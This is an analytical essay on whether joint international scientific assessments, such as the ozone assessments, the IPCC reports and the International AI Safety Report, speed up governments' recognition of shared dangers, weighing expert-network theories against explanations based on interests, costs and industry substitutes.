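# Joint international scientific assessments and how fast governments learn about shared dangers: ozone, climate and AI

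## What a joint scientific assessment is, and how to judge its speed

A joint scientific assessment is a report in which scientists from several countries, working under a mandate from governments or international bodies, judge what is known about a question. The first such reports on the ozone layer appeared in the 1980s, the first on climate change in 1990 and the first on artificial intelligence in 2024. Rival states also take part. American and Soviet scientists worked together on the first climate report, and experts from China, India and the European Union have commented on the AI report.

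Scientists often recognise a danger years before governments admit it, and a government has reasons to distrust a warning from a competitor's experts. A report that scientists from all sides helped to write might shorten the delay. To test this, we need to define what it means for a government to understand a danger and choose the date from which to measure the delay.

### What counts as an assessment

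A widely used definition comes from a Harvard research programme. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and make it public in a form that decision makers can use. "Formal" means an outsider can tell who took part and who issued the result. "Public" excludes a science adviser's confidential briefing to a minister.

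Scientific assessments mostly review existing research rather than produce new research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) runs no experiments; it assesses published literature, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Ozone assessments follow a similar practice. Under the timetable in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 31 May 2022. Clark and colleagues, though, also count some efforts that include new research as assessments.

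A national advisory report can be as good scientifically as a joint one, but fewer governments have reason to trust it. Clark and colleagues describe a school of thought in international relations on which officials assume that other governments put out information to gain an advantage. If that is right, a study by the US National Academy of Sciences will be less persuasive in Moscow or Beijing, however careful it is. A joint team removes some of the reason for suspicion, but not all of it, because the same school would treat a joint report as another instrument of the powerful countries.

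An assessment also differs from a negotiation, in which delegates trade concessions and decide what their states will do. An assessment is supposed to cover only what scientists know and how sure they are. Climate assessment comes close to negotiation because government delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence.

### Ozone, climate and AI: who controls the text

The ozone assessments, led by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), are the oldest of the three. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) lists eleven between 1985 and 2022 in *WMO/UNEP Scientific Assessments of Ozone Depletion*. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, made them a regular obligation. Its *Article 6*, published by the Ozone Secretariat,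 requires member governments to review their controls at least every four years from 1990, and to convene panels of experts beforehand. Governments choose the questions by writing the terms of reference, then mostly leave the work to the experts. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) describes a review meeting at which the panel's co-chairs, lead authors and invited reviewers go over the summary and agree its key messages among themselves. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

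WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. They meet in a plenary, which decides by consensus on outlines, timetables and budgets. Scientists write the chapters, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. Governments then endorse the results in three ways, which the IPCC (2024) describes in its fact sheet on approval. They "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the scientific authors in the room to check each change against the underlying report. They "adopt" the longer synthesis report section by section. They "accept" the full chapters without reviewing the wording, which means only that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced. An assessment cycle usually takes five to seven years, and the seventh (AR7) is under way.

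The *International AI Safety Report* is much newer. The UK government commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the EU (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task. More than 30 people write it, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gives technical feedback but cannot remove text. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the writers had full discretion over its content and that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting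 government. A minister can therefore reject one of its findings without going back on an earlier agreement.

Besides the AI report, there is now the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 experts and first met in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes its mandate as producing annual reports on the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI, with shorter thematic briefs in between.

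### What it means for a government to understand a danger

A country's scientists may be certain of a danger for a decade while its diplomats deny it and its finance ministry has never heard of it. A government therefore doesn't have beliefs in the way a person does, but outsiders can observe its official understanding, meaning the claims about a danger that it states, signs or bases its plans on. Official understanding has three levels of depth.

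At the shallowest level, a government mentions the danger. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 AI report that safety and security "remain critical priorities" as AI systems grow more capable. Such statements show that the subject has come to a minister's attention, but a minister gives up almost nothing by making them.

Signing agreed wording with rivals is a deeper commitment, because each side gives up the option of dismissing the danger as the other's invention. For example, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI.

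A government has learned about a danger most deeply when it plans and spends as if the danger were real. When the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali in November 2026, they already accepted that the ozone layer matters, and they argued over money into the early hours of a Saturday. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they agreed on US$695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, to help developing countries meet their obligations.

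A government can reach the third depth without the second. For example, a navy could raise its piers to cope with rising seas while the same country's diplomats oppose every mention of sea-level rise. Understanding can also go backwards. The United States joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, although the physics of carbon dioxide stayed the same throughout. So a government's acceptance of a danger can be dated, but a later government can reverse it.

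### Four dates

Each case gets four dates:

1. the first expert warning to governments;
2. the first joint assessment;
3. the first text in which rival governments accept the danger;
4. the first binding limits.

The gap between the second and third dates is most relevant to whether assessments speed up learning. The gap between the third and fourth depends more on costs and political will, and it can be short or very long. For ozone it was short. Governments adopted a convention in March 1985 that called for research and monitoring but required no cuts, then adopted a protocol with binding limits in September 1987 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

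The method is less objective than it looks, because someone has to pick the starting point. In 1979 the WMO held a World Climate Conference in Geneva, which appealed to governments to foresee and prevent harmful man-made changes in climate. In 1985 scientists met at Villach in Austria and produced an assessment that put the subject on the political agenda. Governments accepted the danger in a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992. That was thirteen years after Geneva but only seven after Villach, so international science looks more effective if the count starts at Villach.

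There is a bias in the second count. Clark and colleagues credit Villach with transforming the climate issue where earlier assessments had failed to. Anyone who starts the clock at Villach has thrown out the failures and kept the success. The fairer rule is to start from the earliest warning that experts addressed to governments, and to give the later date beside it wherever the choice would change the verdict. (Even Villach has two dates in the literature, since the meeting took place in 1985 and the WMO published the report in 1986.)

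### Why the dates cannot settle the matter

If a government signs a treaty two years after a joint assessment appears, the dates alone don't show whether the assessment persuaded it. A company may have brought a cheap substitute for the harmful product to market in the meantime, or a frightening discovery may have moved the scientists and the ministers at the same time. Cash and Clark (2001), in *From Science to Policy*, call the link from ideas to action "notoriously difficult to document", because so many other factors and delays come in between.

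Government interest may also lead to assessments. Cash and Clark note that the 1985 ozone assessment came out when the main players in a future ozone agreement were already looking for an authoritative one, and that governments requested the IPCC's work. A government that asks for a report has usually begun to take the subject seriously. If assessments tend to appear when governments are ready to listen, they will seem to work even if they add little.

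Dates can also fail to show real influence. The Harvard group first looked for changed policies but found this too narrow, so it also looked for changes in who takes part in a debate, what they believe and how they frame the problem. Cash and Clark give the example of an ozone panel whose findings changed how companies approached CFC regulation, which no list of treaties would show. But claims of influence this broad are hard to refute, because almost any long report changes the terms someone uses.

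Dates can be used to rule out explanations. The Bletchley declaration came in November 2023, six months before even the interim AI report, so the joint assessment was not what got rival governments to sign that first text. Stronger conclusions require other evidence, such as records of what officials believed before and after, or differences between countries that received the same report. Clark and colleagues point to work by Frank Biermann on why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had so much less influence in India than in developed countries. The science in the reports was the same everywhere, so their content alone cannot explain the difference.

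### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Some reports influence governments while others of equal quality do not. The best-known explanation is that an assessment's intended users must see it as having three qualities. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines them roughly as follows.

Credibility means that the user finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few ministers can check an atmospheric model, so they judge a report by who wrote it, which institution backs it, and whether interested parties seem to have influenced the results. Legitimacy means that the user regards the process as fair and believes it considered people in their position. Relevance (which the researchers call "salience") means that the information bears on a decision the user faces and arrives in time for it.

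All three qualities depend on the audience's judgement, so a report can be credible to readers in London but illegitimate to readers in Delhi. Cash and colleagues also argue that if an audience finds a report badly lacking in one quality, strength in the other two will not make up for it.

Their favourite example of a failed assessment is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which UNEP presented in November 1995 at a meeting of the governments that had joined the biodiversity treaty. It ran to more than 1,000 pages and involved more than 1,500 scientists. Reviewers liked it, but the governments it was written for largely ignored it. Some developing countries were openly hostile, and one of the scientists involved said that it "sank like a lead balloon". Cash and Clark attribute this to the organisers' attempt to keep the assessment independent of the treaty's politics. Some governments in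 the treaty had refused to condone any outside assessment, and much of the text covered matters that no government had to decide.

The framework is useful but should be used with caution. Clark and colleagues say they set out to explore propositions rather than test them, and they treat the three qualities as necessary for influence, not sufficient. The 2002 paper drew on American water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries, which are very different from rivalry between great powers. It is also easy, in hindsight, to find a quality that any failed report lacked. And policymakers may not think in these terms. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* used more than seventy interviews with policymakers in the urban water sector to argue that the three qualities mostly reflect scientists' views. Its own list is applicability,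 comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Urban water policy is also very different from foreign policy, but the emphasis on timing seems right for a question about speed.

Raising one quality can lower another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will be more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Keeping officials out protects credibility but risks a repeat of the biodiversity assessment. Including more countries makes the process fairer but usually slower, and some readers will think the science has suffered. The Ozone Secretariat counted 66 people for the 2026 scientific review meeting, and only six came from the developing countries to which the treaty gives special terms. The group was strong in expertise but did not represent those countries well. These qualities don't always conflict, because a group that is finally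 heard may also find the report more relevant.

Governments fought over how much influence they should have over the UN AI Panel when they designed it. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had earlier negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that his side wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger part in nominating its experts. The richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides had a point, because the developing countries were defending the panel's legitimacy and the richer countries its credibility.

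The bargain is harder for AI because assessments need to be fast. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. A slow report prolongs the wait. Yet Pouget and colleagues point out that relying only on peer-reviewed research, which helps credibility, excludes the most current information, much of which is held inside AI companies. They concluded that no single body could meet all these demands, so they proposed both a broad UN report that governments help to write over several years and a narrower annual report on advanced AI that independent scientists control.

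## The view that shared assessments speed up government learning

Supporters of joint assessments argue that a government often doesn't know where its interests lie. A finance ministry can estimate what a tariff will cost, but it can't work out from its own records what a refrigerant gas does to the upper atmosphere. Officials can't judge how such a gas affects their country's interests until someone explains the causes and effects. If the same experts explain them to several governments at once, those governments may reach similar conclusions at about the same time, even if they are rivals.

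### Haas's theory of expert networks

The political scientist Peter Haas turned this idea into a theory. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expertise and diplomacy, Haas (1992) describes what he calls epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

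This definition excludes many groups. Economists as a whole have no common policy aim, so they are a profession rather than an epistemic community, though Keynesians might qualify. A lobby has a policy aim but no shared view of causes. Haas thinks members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while a lobby would carry on. Probably few groups of experts would pass that test every time.

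According to the theory, officials turn to experts when they face a problem they don't understand, often after a crisis has upset their routines. The experts' explanation narrows the range of options that look sensible. Some experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, so their influence outlasts the crisis. Officials in one country then influence officials in others. Haas accepts that states pursue power and wealth, but he thinks they also want to reduce their uncertainty, which gives experts a chance to influence them.

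He also accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and that leaders sometimes consult them to justify a policy they already wanted, or to spread the blame if it fails. He studies the experts' influence and does not claim that they are right. A network could in principle quickly lead many governments to the same mistake.

Haas's own case study of ozone, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on more than 35 interviews. It concludes that a network of scientists and sympathetic officials affected when and how strictly governments restricted CFCs. The network's most important achievement was influencing the US government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the situation for every other government and firm. This is a little different from many governments learning together, because some of the others may have followed the United States and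 DuPont without learning much about the atmosphere.

Richard Benedick, the State Department official who negotiated for the United States on ozone, also gives science the leading role. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) presented the treaty to a Senate committee as an example of "Science Serving Public Policy". The title of his earlier article, "The Indispensable Element in the Montreal Ozone Protocol", refers to science. In a 2001 address to American physicists, he recalled that people first derided the theory of ozone loss, then fought over it, before it proved true.

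Benedick took part in the negotiations, but he is not an independent witness. A chart of Haas's network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Benedick and a more senior State Department official, John Negroponte, alongside the atmospheric scientists. If the officials who made the policy count as members of the network, it is partly true by definition that the network influenced the policy.

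Later research has done little to fix this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most studies looked at single cases, mostly groups of scientists. We can't learn from a single success how often similar networks failed.

### The same argument for AI

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues applied the argument to AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The group included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report. One body they considered, a Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together under governments to assess what advanced systems can do, how dangerous they are and how regulation affects innovation. They reasoned that experts' disagreement about the dangers made collective action harder, and that governments might need to act before any harm occurred.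 If the experts came to agree, governments might come to want the same precautions.

They were not sure it would work. They noted that 234 scientists from 66 countries had written a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers, whereas AI risk had no research field of that size. A commission would therefore have less established science to hold back political interests. They concluded that it might fail to build a consensus, especially if it tried to represent many countries, and that less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change. Haas's theory gives a further reason for doubt, since he writes that politics tends to decide the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions.

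Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation. This claim is too strong if it means that progress requires a joint report, because governments had joined the biodiversity treaty before UNEP presented its assessment to them in 1995.

Pouget and colleagues doubted whether one institution could do the whole job, so they proposed two reports. The broad UN report would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. Many countries, including China and France, worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about its dangers, and a report on risks alone might lose their support. Pouget and colleagues thought reaching agreement would be valuable in itself, since the officials involved would also take part in domestic policymaking and other international talks.

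Governments might endorse the list of questions for the annual report by independent scientists, but little else. The writers would then be free to attempt forecasts and scenarios, which governments could easily politicise if they drafted the text.

Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host for the annual report. The national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, had the closest contact with the technology, but only a small group of friendly countries had them. The OECD had long experience producing annual expert reports but was seen as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. Whichever organization hosted the report, the UN could formally request it each year as an input to the UN's own report, but would have no power to delay it.

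The UN AI Panel departs from this plan by combining features that Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep separate, since its experts are supposed to report every year under the UN's name. They had warned that a UN process led only by scientists might provide less information about risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

### One report instead of several rival ones

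When each government relies on its own scientists, negotiators can spend years arguing about whose figures are right. A joint report gives them one set of figures, and nobody has to admit that a rival's experts were correct.

Shared assessments also help countries that lack their own. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) draws lessons for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR). It points out that some developing countries cannot afford extensive climate assessments and rely on the IPCC's reports to set national priorities and negotiating positions. But the IPCC's first chairman said that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments that their own scientists and policymakers had no part in.

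If a joint report works in this way, delegates should stop quoting national studies against one another, and countries with opposite interests should describe the science in similar words. Their arguments should move from whether the danger exists to who pays for dealing with it. National reports can continue. Britain's ozone review group published its own in 1987 and 1988, after the first joint assessment. Those reports would count against the view only if they contradicted the joint one.

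### Scientists who brief their own ministries

A minister may find it easier to ignore a foreign document than a respected scientist from the national weather service who helped write it. Haas thinks experts have the most lasting influence when they hold posts inside government, and the growth of the state gave them more of these posts. By his figures, the number of independent countries grew from about 70 around 1950 to 140 by 1975, and the number of ministries grew from 850 to 2,500. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources.

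If this view is right, a country with many scientists on the author teams should change its position earlier than a similar country with few. The ministries that employ those scientists should change first, and the new position should survive a change of minister. Haas and his fellow contributors tried similar comparisons between countries with and without active expert networks, and within one country over time.

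It is difficult to compare participating and non-participating countries fairly, because a government that already cares about a danger is more likely to nominate scientists to study it. The best test would use a country whose participation rose or fell for a reason unrelated to that concern. The IPCC's trust fund pays for delegates and authors from developing countries to travel to meetings, so a change in who qualifies for the money might provide such a case.

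### Common terms and units

Governments can't bargain over a 50 per cent cut until they agree what they are cutting. In the ozone talks of 1987, for example, the United States proposed to define a country's consumption of CFCs as production minus exports, plus imports, minus any amount destroyed. A limit on production would instead count the CFCs a country exported, which would make a large difference to a country that exported most of what it made.

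Assessment bodies can supply definitions like this. The IPCC publishes the methods that governments use to count their greenhouse gas emissions, so a tonne of methane in one country's accounts means roughly the same as a tonne in another's. Ho and colleagues similarly suggested that a commission for AI might begin with a document setting out a common language for research that was scattered across different groups at the time.

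If shared terms speed up agreement, one would expect treaty drafts to use them, and delegates to spend less time on how to measure things and more on how much to cut. The second round of ozone limits fits this pattern. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the 1990 negotiations in London were based on a report that combined the findings of the treaty's expert panels, the work of more than 500 people.

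However, terms also pass from governments to scientific assessments. The American formula for consumption appeared in a government's position paper. Hughes and colleagues note that negotiators made 1.5°C a goal for limiting warming, and that the IPCC then had to assess it. A term that appears in both a report and a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the report influenced the treaty, unless we know where the term appeared first.

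### A publication date

Governments can put off an uncomfortable subject for a long time if nothing forces them to discuss it. A report with a fixed date gives officials a deadline for reading the draft, asking other departments for comments, and deciding what the minister will tell journalists. AI summits have set similar deadlines. The UK government timed the interim AI report for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition was due in time for the next summit, in Paris.

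If this view is right, governments should produce a burst of internal briefings and public statements around the date each assessment is published, including governments that had previously said nothing. These bursts should also appear when no disaster has been in the news, since a disaster would prompt statements anyway.

A fixed schedule of assessments can also give governments a reason to wait. Haas observes that officials may use expert information to justify a "wait and watch" policy and leave the responsibility to their successors. If the next assessment is three years away, a minister can say it is too early to decide. The deadline therefore works best when a decision is tied to it. The Paris Agreement has done this for climate since its first global stocktake, a review of collective progress held every five years, with IPCC reports as a formal input. Countries still choose their own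 targets afterwards, however.

### An experiment with climate negotiators

All of these arguments depend on officials changing their minds when they see good evidence. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, tested this at the 2015 Paris summit. They held in-person interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries. About half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

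The researchers first asked each person to assume that all countries kept their current climate pledges and to give the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2 and 3°C, between 3 and 4°C, or above 4°C. They then showed one possible path for emissions, roughly flat after 2030, and the warming that 30 climate models from the latest IPCC assessment implied for it. Finally, they told people to take that path as given and asked for the four probabilities again.

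Most officials moved their answers towards the model results, but not far. About 19 per cent adopted the results almost exactly, 61 per cent moved towards them, and 18 per cent did not change any of their four answers. Bosetti and colleagues also measured the distance between each person's answers and the models, taking the square root of the summed squared differences across the four temperature ranges. The average distance fell from 0.41 to 0.32, where zero is a perfect match. The officials therefore closed a little over a fifth of the gap on average, and their new answers remained closer to their old ones than to the models.

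In May 2016 the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with European business students who had spent months preparing to play national delegates in a mock negotiation. (The paper gives their number as 140 in one place and 113 in another.) The students started with similar expectations to the policymakers but moved further towards the models' results, and 25 per cent adopted those results almost exactly. Among the policymakers in Paris, active negotiators ended up further from the models' results than the others.

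The negotiators may have been reluctant to give an answer that differed from their country's position. The policymakers as a group were also more confident in their first answers than the students, with a median of 5 against 4 on a seven-point scale. But they were not clearly being unreasonable. An early version of the paper called adopting the forecast the rational response for anyone without special knowledge, but the journal version allows that people who knew about the controversies over the forecasts could sensibly give more weight to their own views. Some may also have ignored the instruction to take the emissions path as given and answered based on what they thought countries would really do.

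Chart design made some difference. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three charts. The plainest showed the models' average and a box containing 90 per cent of their results, another added dots for the models outside the box, and the most detailed had a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the most detailed chart were more likely to move closer to the forecasts, except in the range above 4°C. The students showed no such effect, and among the policymakers it was not statistically significant on other measures, including overall distance. It would therefore be unwise to redesign IPCC reports on this evidence alone.

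The first answers are also relevant to the idea that one report replaces rival national views. By 2015 the IPCC had published five full assessments, yet policymakers from vulnerable and emerging economies still expected more warming than those from OECD countries. Compared with the OECD group, they put the chance of 2 to 3°C about 14 percentage points lower and the chance of more than 4°C about 7 to 10 points higher. This may reflect different guesses about future emissions rather than disagreement about the physics, since the question did not specify emissions after 2030.

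The experiment counts against the simple claim that officials learn by reading a report, but it is less informative about joint assessments as a whole. Everyone saw results from the same international source, so we can't tell whether a national source would have changed their estimates less. The researchers also measured private estimates after a short interview, whereas governments in an assessment have years of drafts and meetings in which to form an official position.

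### When governments take up IPCC findings

Hughes and colleagues think the years spent preparing a report matter a great deal, because governments start to absorb it long before it comes out. They drew on Hannah Hughes's research on the IPCC since 2008, and on interviews and discussions with 14 people who had worked in the organisation or studied it. In their account, officials who comment on a draft have to learn the subject, and if several departments contribute, the government may settle on a common position. One participant said this creates "ownership" of the result.

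Much depends on the national focal point, the official or office that handles a government's dealings with the IPCC. Most focal points are in environment or climate departments or weather services, and some lack the staff or authority to involve the rest of the government. Those with both may hold seminars for officials across government when a report appears. The IPCC also picks out short headline statements that officials can easily pass on to ministers.

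This is plausible, and it would explain why a few minutes with a chart had so little effect in Paris. But the evidence comes largely from people close to the IPCC, and the study does not measure what governments believed before and after a report. The study also suggests that many governments get little of the benefit. Of the IPCC's 195 members, roughly 120 attend its plenary sessions and only about 40 take an active part. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, so participation extends beyond rich countries. However, a government can take an active part to weaken a text as well as to learn from it.

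Hughes and colleagues treat the 1992 climate convention as a measure of the IPCC's success, because the panel's first report gave negotiators a shared base of knowledge. Yet they accept that the IPCC may not have been the convention's main driver.

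## The view that interests, substitutes and shocks move governments first

If the IPCC was not the main driver of the climate convention, other causes must explain much of why governments agreed to it. Many political scientists and economists look at how much a danger would harm a country and how much it would cost to prevent. A government that calls a chemical harmful will soon face demands to close the factories that make it, so it has a reason to question the science for as long as those factories have nothing else to sell. Once they have a replacement, the government loses very little by admitting the danger. A frightening event can also give a government a reason to act, because voters may punish ministers who do nothing. On this view, a joint report mostly gives governments a respectable reason for something they were already going to do.

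### Vulnerability and the cost of cutting pollution

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta published the simplest version of this idea in 1994, then restated it and replied to their critics in *National Self-interest* (2002). They score each country as high or low, compared with other countries, on how badly the damage would hurt it (ecological vulnerability) and how much it would have to spend to reduce the pollution (abatement cost). This gives four types of country.

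A country that is highly vulnerable to the damage and would pay little to prevent it is a "pusher" and should demand strict rules. A country with low vulnerability and high prevention costs is a "dragger" and should resist them. "Intermediates" are highly vulnerable but also face high costs, while "bystanders" would lose little from the damage and pay little to prevent it. Both groups should take positions between those of the pushers and the draggers.

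In early 1987, the United States was highly vulnerable to ozone loss and could control CFCs at low cost. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs. The country had already banned CFCs in most spray cans, and the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost $21 billion. This combination of high vulnerability and low cost makes the United States a "pusher", which fits its negotiators' request for cuts of 95 per cent.

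Britain's costs were higher. Its companies still sold CFCs for spray cans, CFC exports earned foreign currency, and the government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Britain's vulnerability is harder to score. The extra skin cancer would mainly affect light-skinned people, so Britain should count as highly vulnerable, which would make it an intermediate. But European governments, including Britain's, thought the forecasts were speculative. If we score the vulnerability British officials perceived, Britain becomes a dragger, which matches how it behaved.

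Countries can also change type when technology gets cheaper. By 1990 ICI had realised that it could make money from substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a timetable to end CFC production.

Scoring countries this way is difficult, however. The original 1994 analysis classed the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, yet both supported large reductions by the end of the talks. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that their predictions mostly held for ozone, but that for acid rain in Europe only the pushers behaved as expected. They also describe a test by Rowlands, who scored 24 countries on climate change and found that 11 acted as the model predicted. He sorted their responses into three kinds, so random guessing would have got about eight right.

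Another study they discuss, by Kawashima, used interviews to explain the climate policies of five industrialised countries. In the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, political leaders had pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the evidence about damage or cost. Neither a theory of interests nor Haas's theory of experts explains this well.

### Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto

In the ozone talks, the United States wanted deep cuts in CFCs while Europe urged delay, but in the climate talks Europe wanted limits on greenhouse gases and the United States refused them. It is hard to explain this reversal by saying that one side respects science or cares about the environment more than the other. Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks the Americans made roughly the same calculation both times and got different answers.

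His figures for the United States, in billions of dollars, are as follows:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all parties comply (1985 dollars) | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal's cuts, United States alone (1985 dollars) | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol, all parties comply (1990 dollars) | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto's cuts, United States alone (1990 dollars) | 0 | 325 |

The ozone treaty offered the United States about $170 in benefits for every dollar it spent. Even if every other country had carried on as before, the United States would have gained about $65 per dollar. Under Kyoto, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding limits for rich countries, it would have spent about $27 for each dollar of benefit.

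The ozone figures come from the EPA, and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, largely because it put no limits on China, India and other developing countries. Their cost estimate ranged from $91 billion if every country could trade emission permits to $852 billion if none could. Sunstein uses these numbers to show what American officials would have believed at the time, without endorsing them, and he admits that two treaties are not much to generalise from.

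American politics fits his account fairly well. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action on ozone under a Republican president who was not known for environmentalism. Ten years later, under a Democratic president, it voted unanimously against any climate deal that would harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments.

Senators do not vote by consulting cost-benefit analyses, so Sunstein needs to explain how costs and benefits affected their votes. For ozone he has some direct evidence from the executive branch. The EPA wanted strict controls, and the White House budget office opposed them until a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Benedick, who usually credits science for the treaty, called that study "a major break" in his history of the talks. Outside the executive branch, Sunstein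 relies on a looser claim, that politicians sensed the stakes intuitively and took the lack of serious industry opposition as a sign that costs were low.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss. This is a fair criticism of his comparison, but it doesn't contradict the wider view. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, according to Grundmann (2018), *Ozone and climate governance*, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. A danger with that many sources is more expensive to prevent and has more opponents, as the theory of interests would lead us to expect.

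### Barrett on why countries join and comply

Even if every government accepts that a danger is real, each can do better by letting the others pay to prevent it, since it will enjoy the cleaner atmosphere whether or not it contributes. Factories may also move to countries outside a treaty, which would give those countries jobs and make the members' efforts less effective.

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must give countries a reason to join and a reason to keep their promises after joining. The ozone treaty had trade sanctions for breaking its limits, which Kyoto lacked, and Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the ozone treaty's success partly to the credibility of those sanctions. The ozone treaty also later added money for poorer countries, initially about $400 million.

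The United States had a strong interest in getting other countries to join the treaty. Sunstein reports a forecast that the world would lose half its ozone layer by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent with the treaty. Acting alone was worth the money for several decades, but it would eventually have prevented almost none of the loss.

Barrett doubts that the ozone solution would transfer easily to climate. Trade restrictions strong enough to work might not be credible or legitimate, so he recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. If he is right, a joint assessment could bring all governments to the same official understanding and still have little effect on when they adopt binding limits.

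### DuPont and the substitutes

In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's. In 1975 it promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone. For about a decade it argued that the evidence was not good enough. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits.

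Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think DuPont's economic interests explain much of the change in its position on CFC regulation. The collapse of the American spray-can market left producers with too many factories, and CFC prices, after inflation, stayed flat for over a decade. European firms kept selling to spray-can makers and gained market share. By the 1980s the two main CFCs earned DuPont little profit.

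DuPont's scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. The replacements would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. Government limits on CFCs could create a market for them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the extra cost, since the gas was a small part of the price, and DuPont expected its research skills to give it an advantage over its rivals. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a secret breakthrough.

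In its own explanation, DuPont wrote that it saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, but that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to do so. It concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit" worldwide emissions. It also said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if someone provided the incentives. A company would rather cite prudence than profit, but both motives could have been real. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to the economic explanation, says that the reasons for the change remain unclear.

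### Litfin and Grundmann on agreement without consensus

Karen Litfin and Reiner Grundmann also doubt that a scientific consensus produced the ozone treaty. They think governments acted while the science was still uncertain because one way of describing the problem had prevailed over others, not because of a calculation of costs.

According to *Science backs the politically correct*, a review on India Environment Portal, Litfin's book *Ozone Discourses* argues that knowledge and power shape each other. Haas studies the experts, while Litfin studies how people on each side framed and interpreted the knowledge they had. People can read the same forecast as a reason to wait for better data or to act before it is too late.

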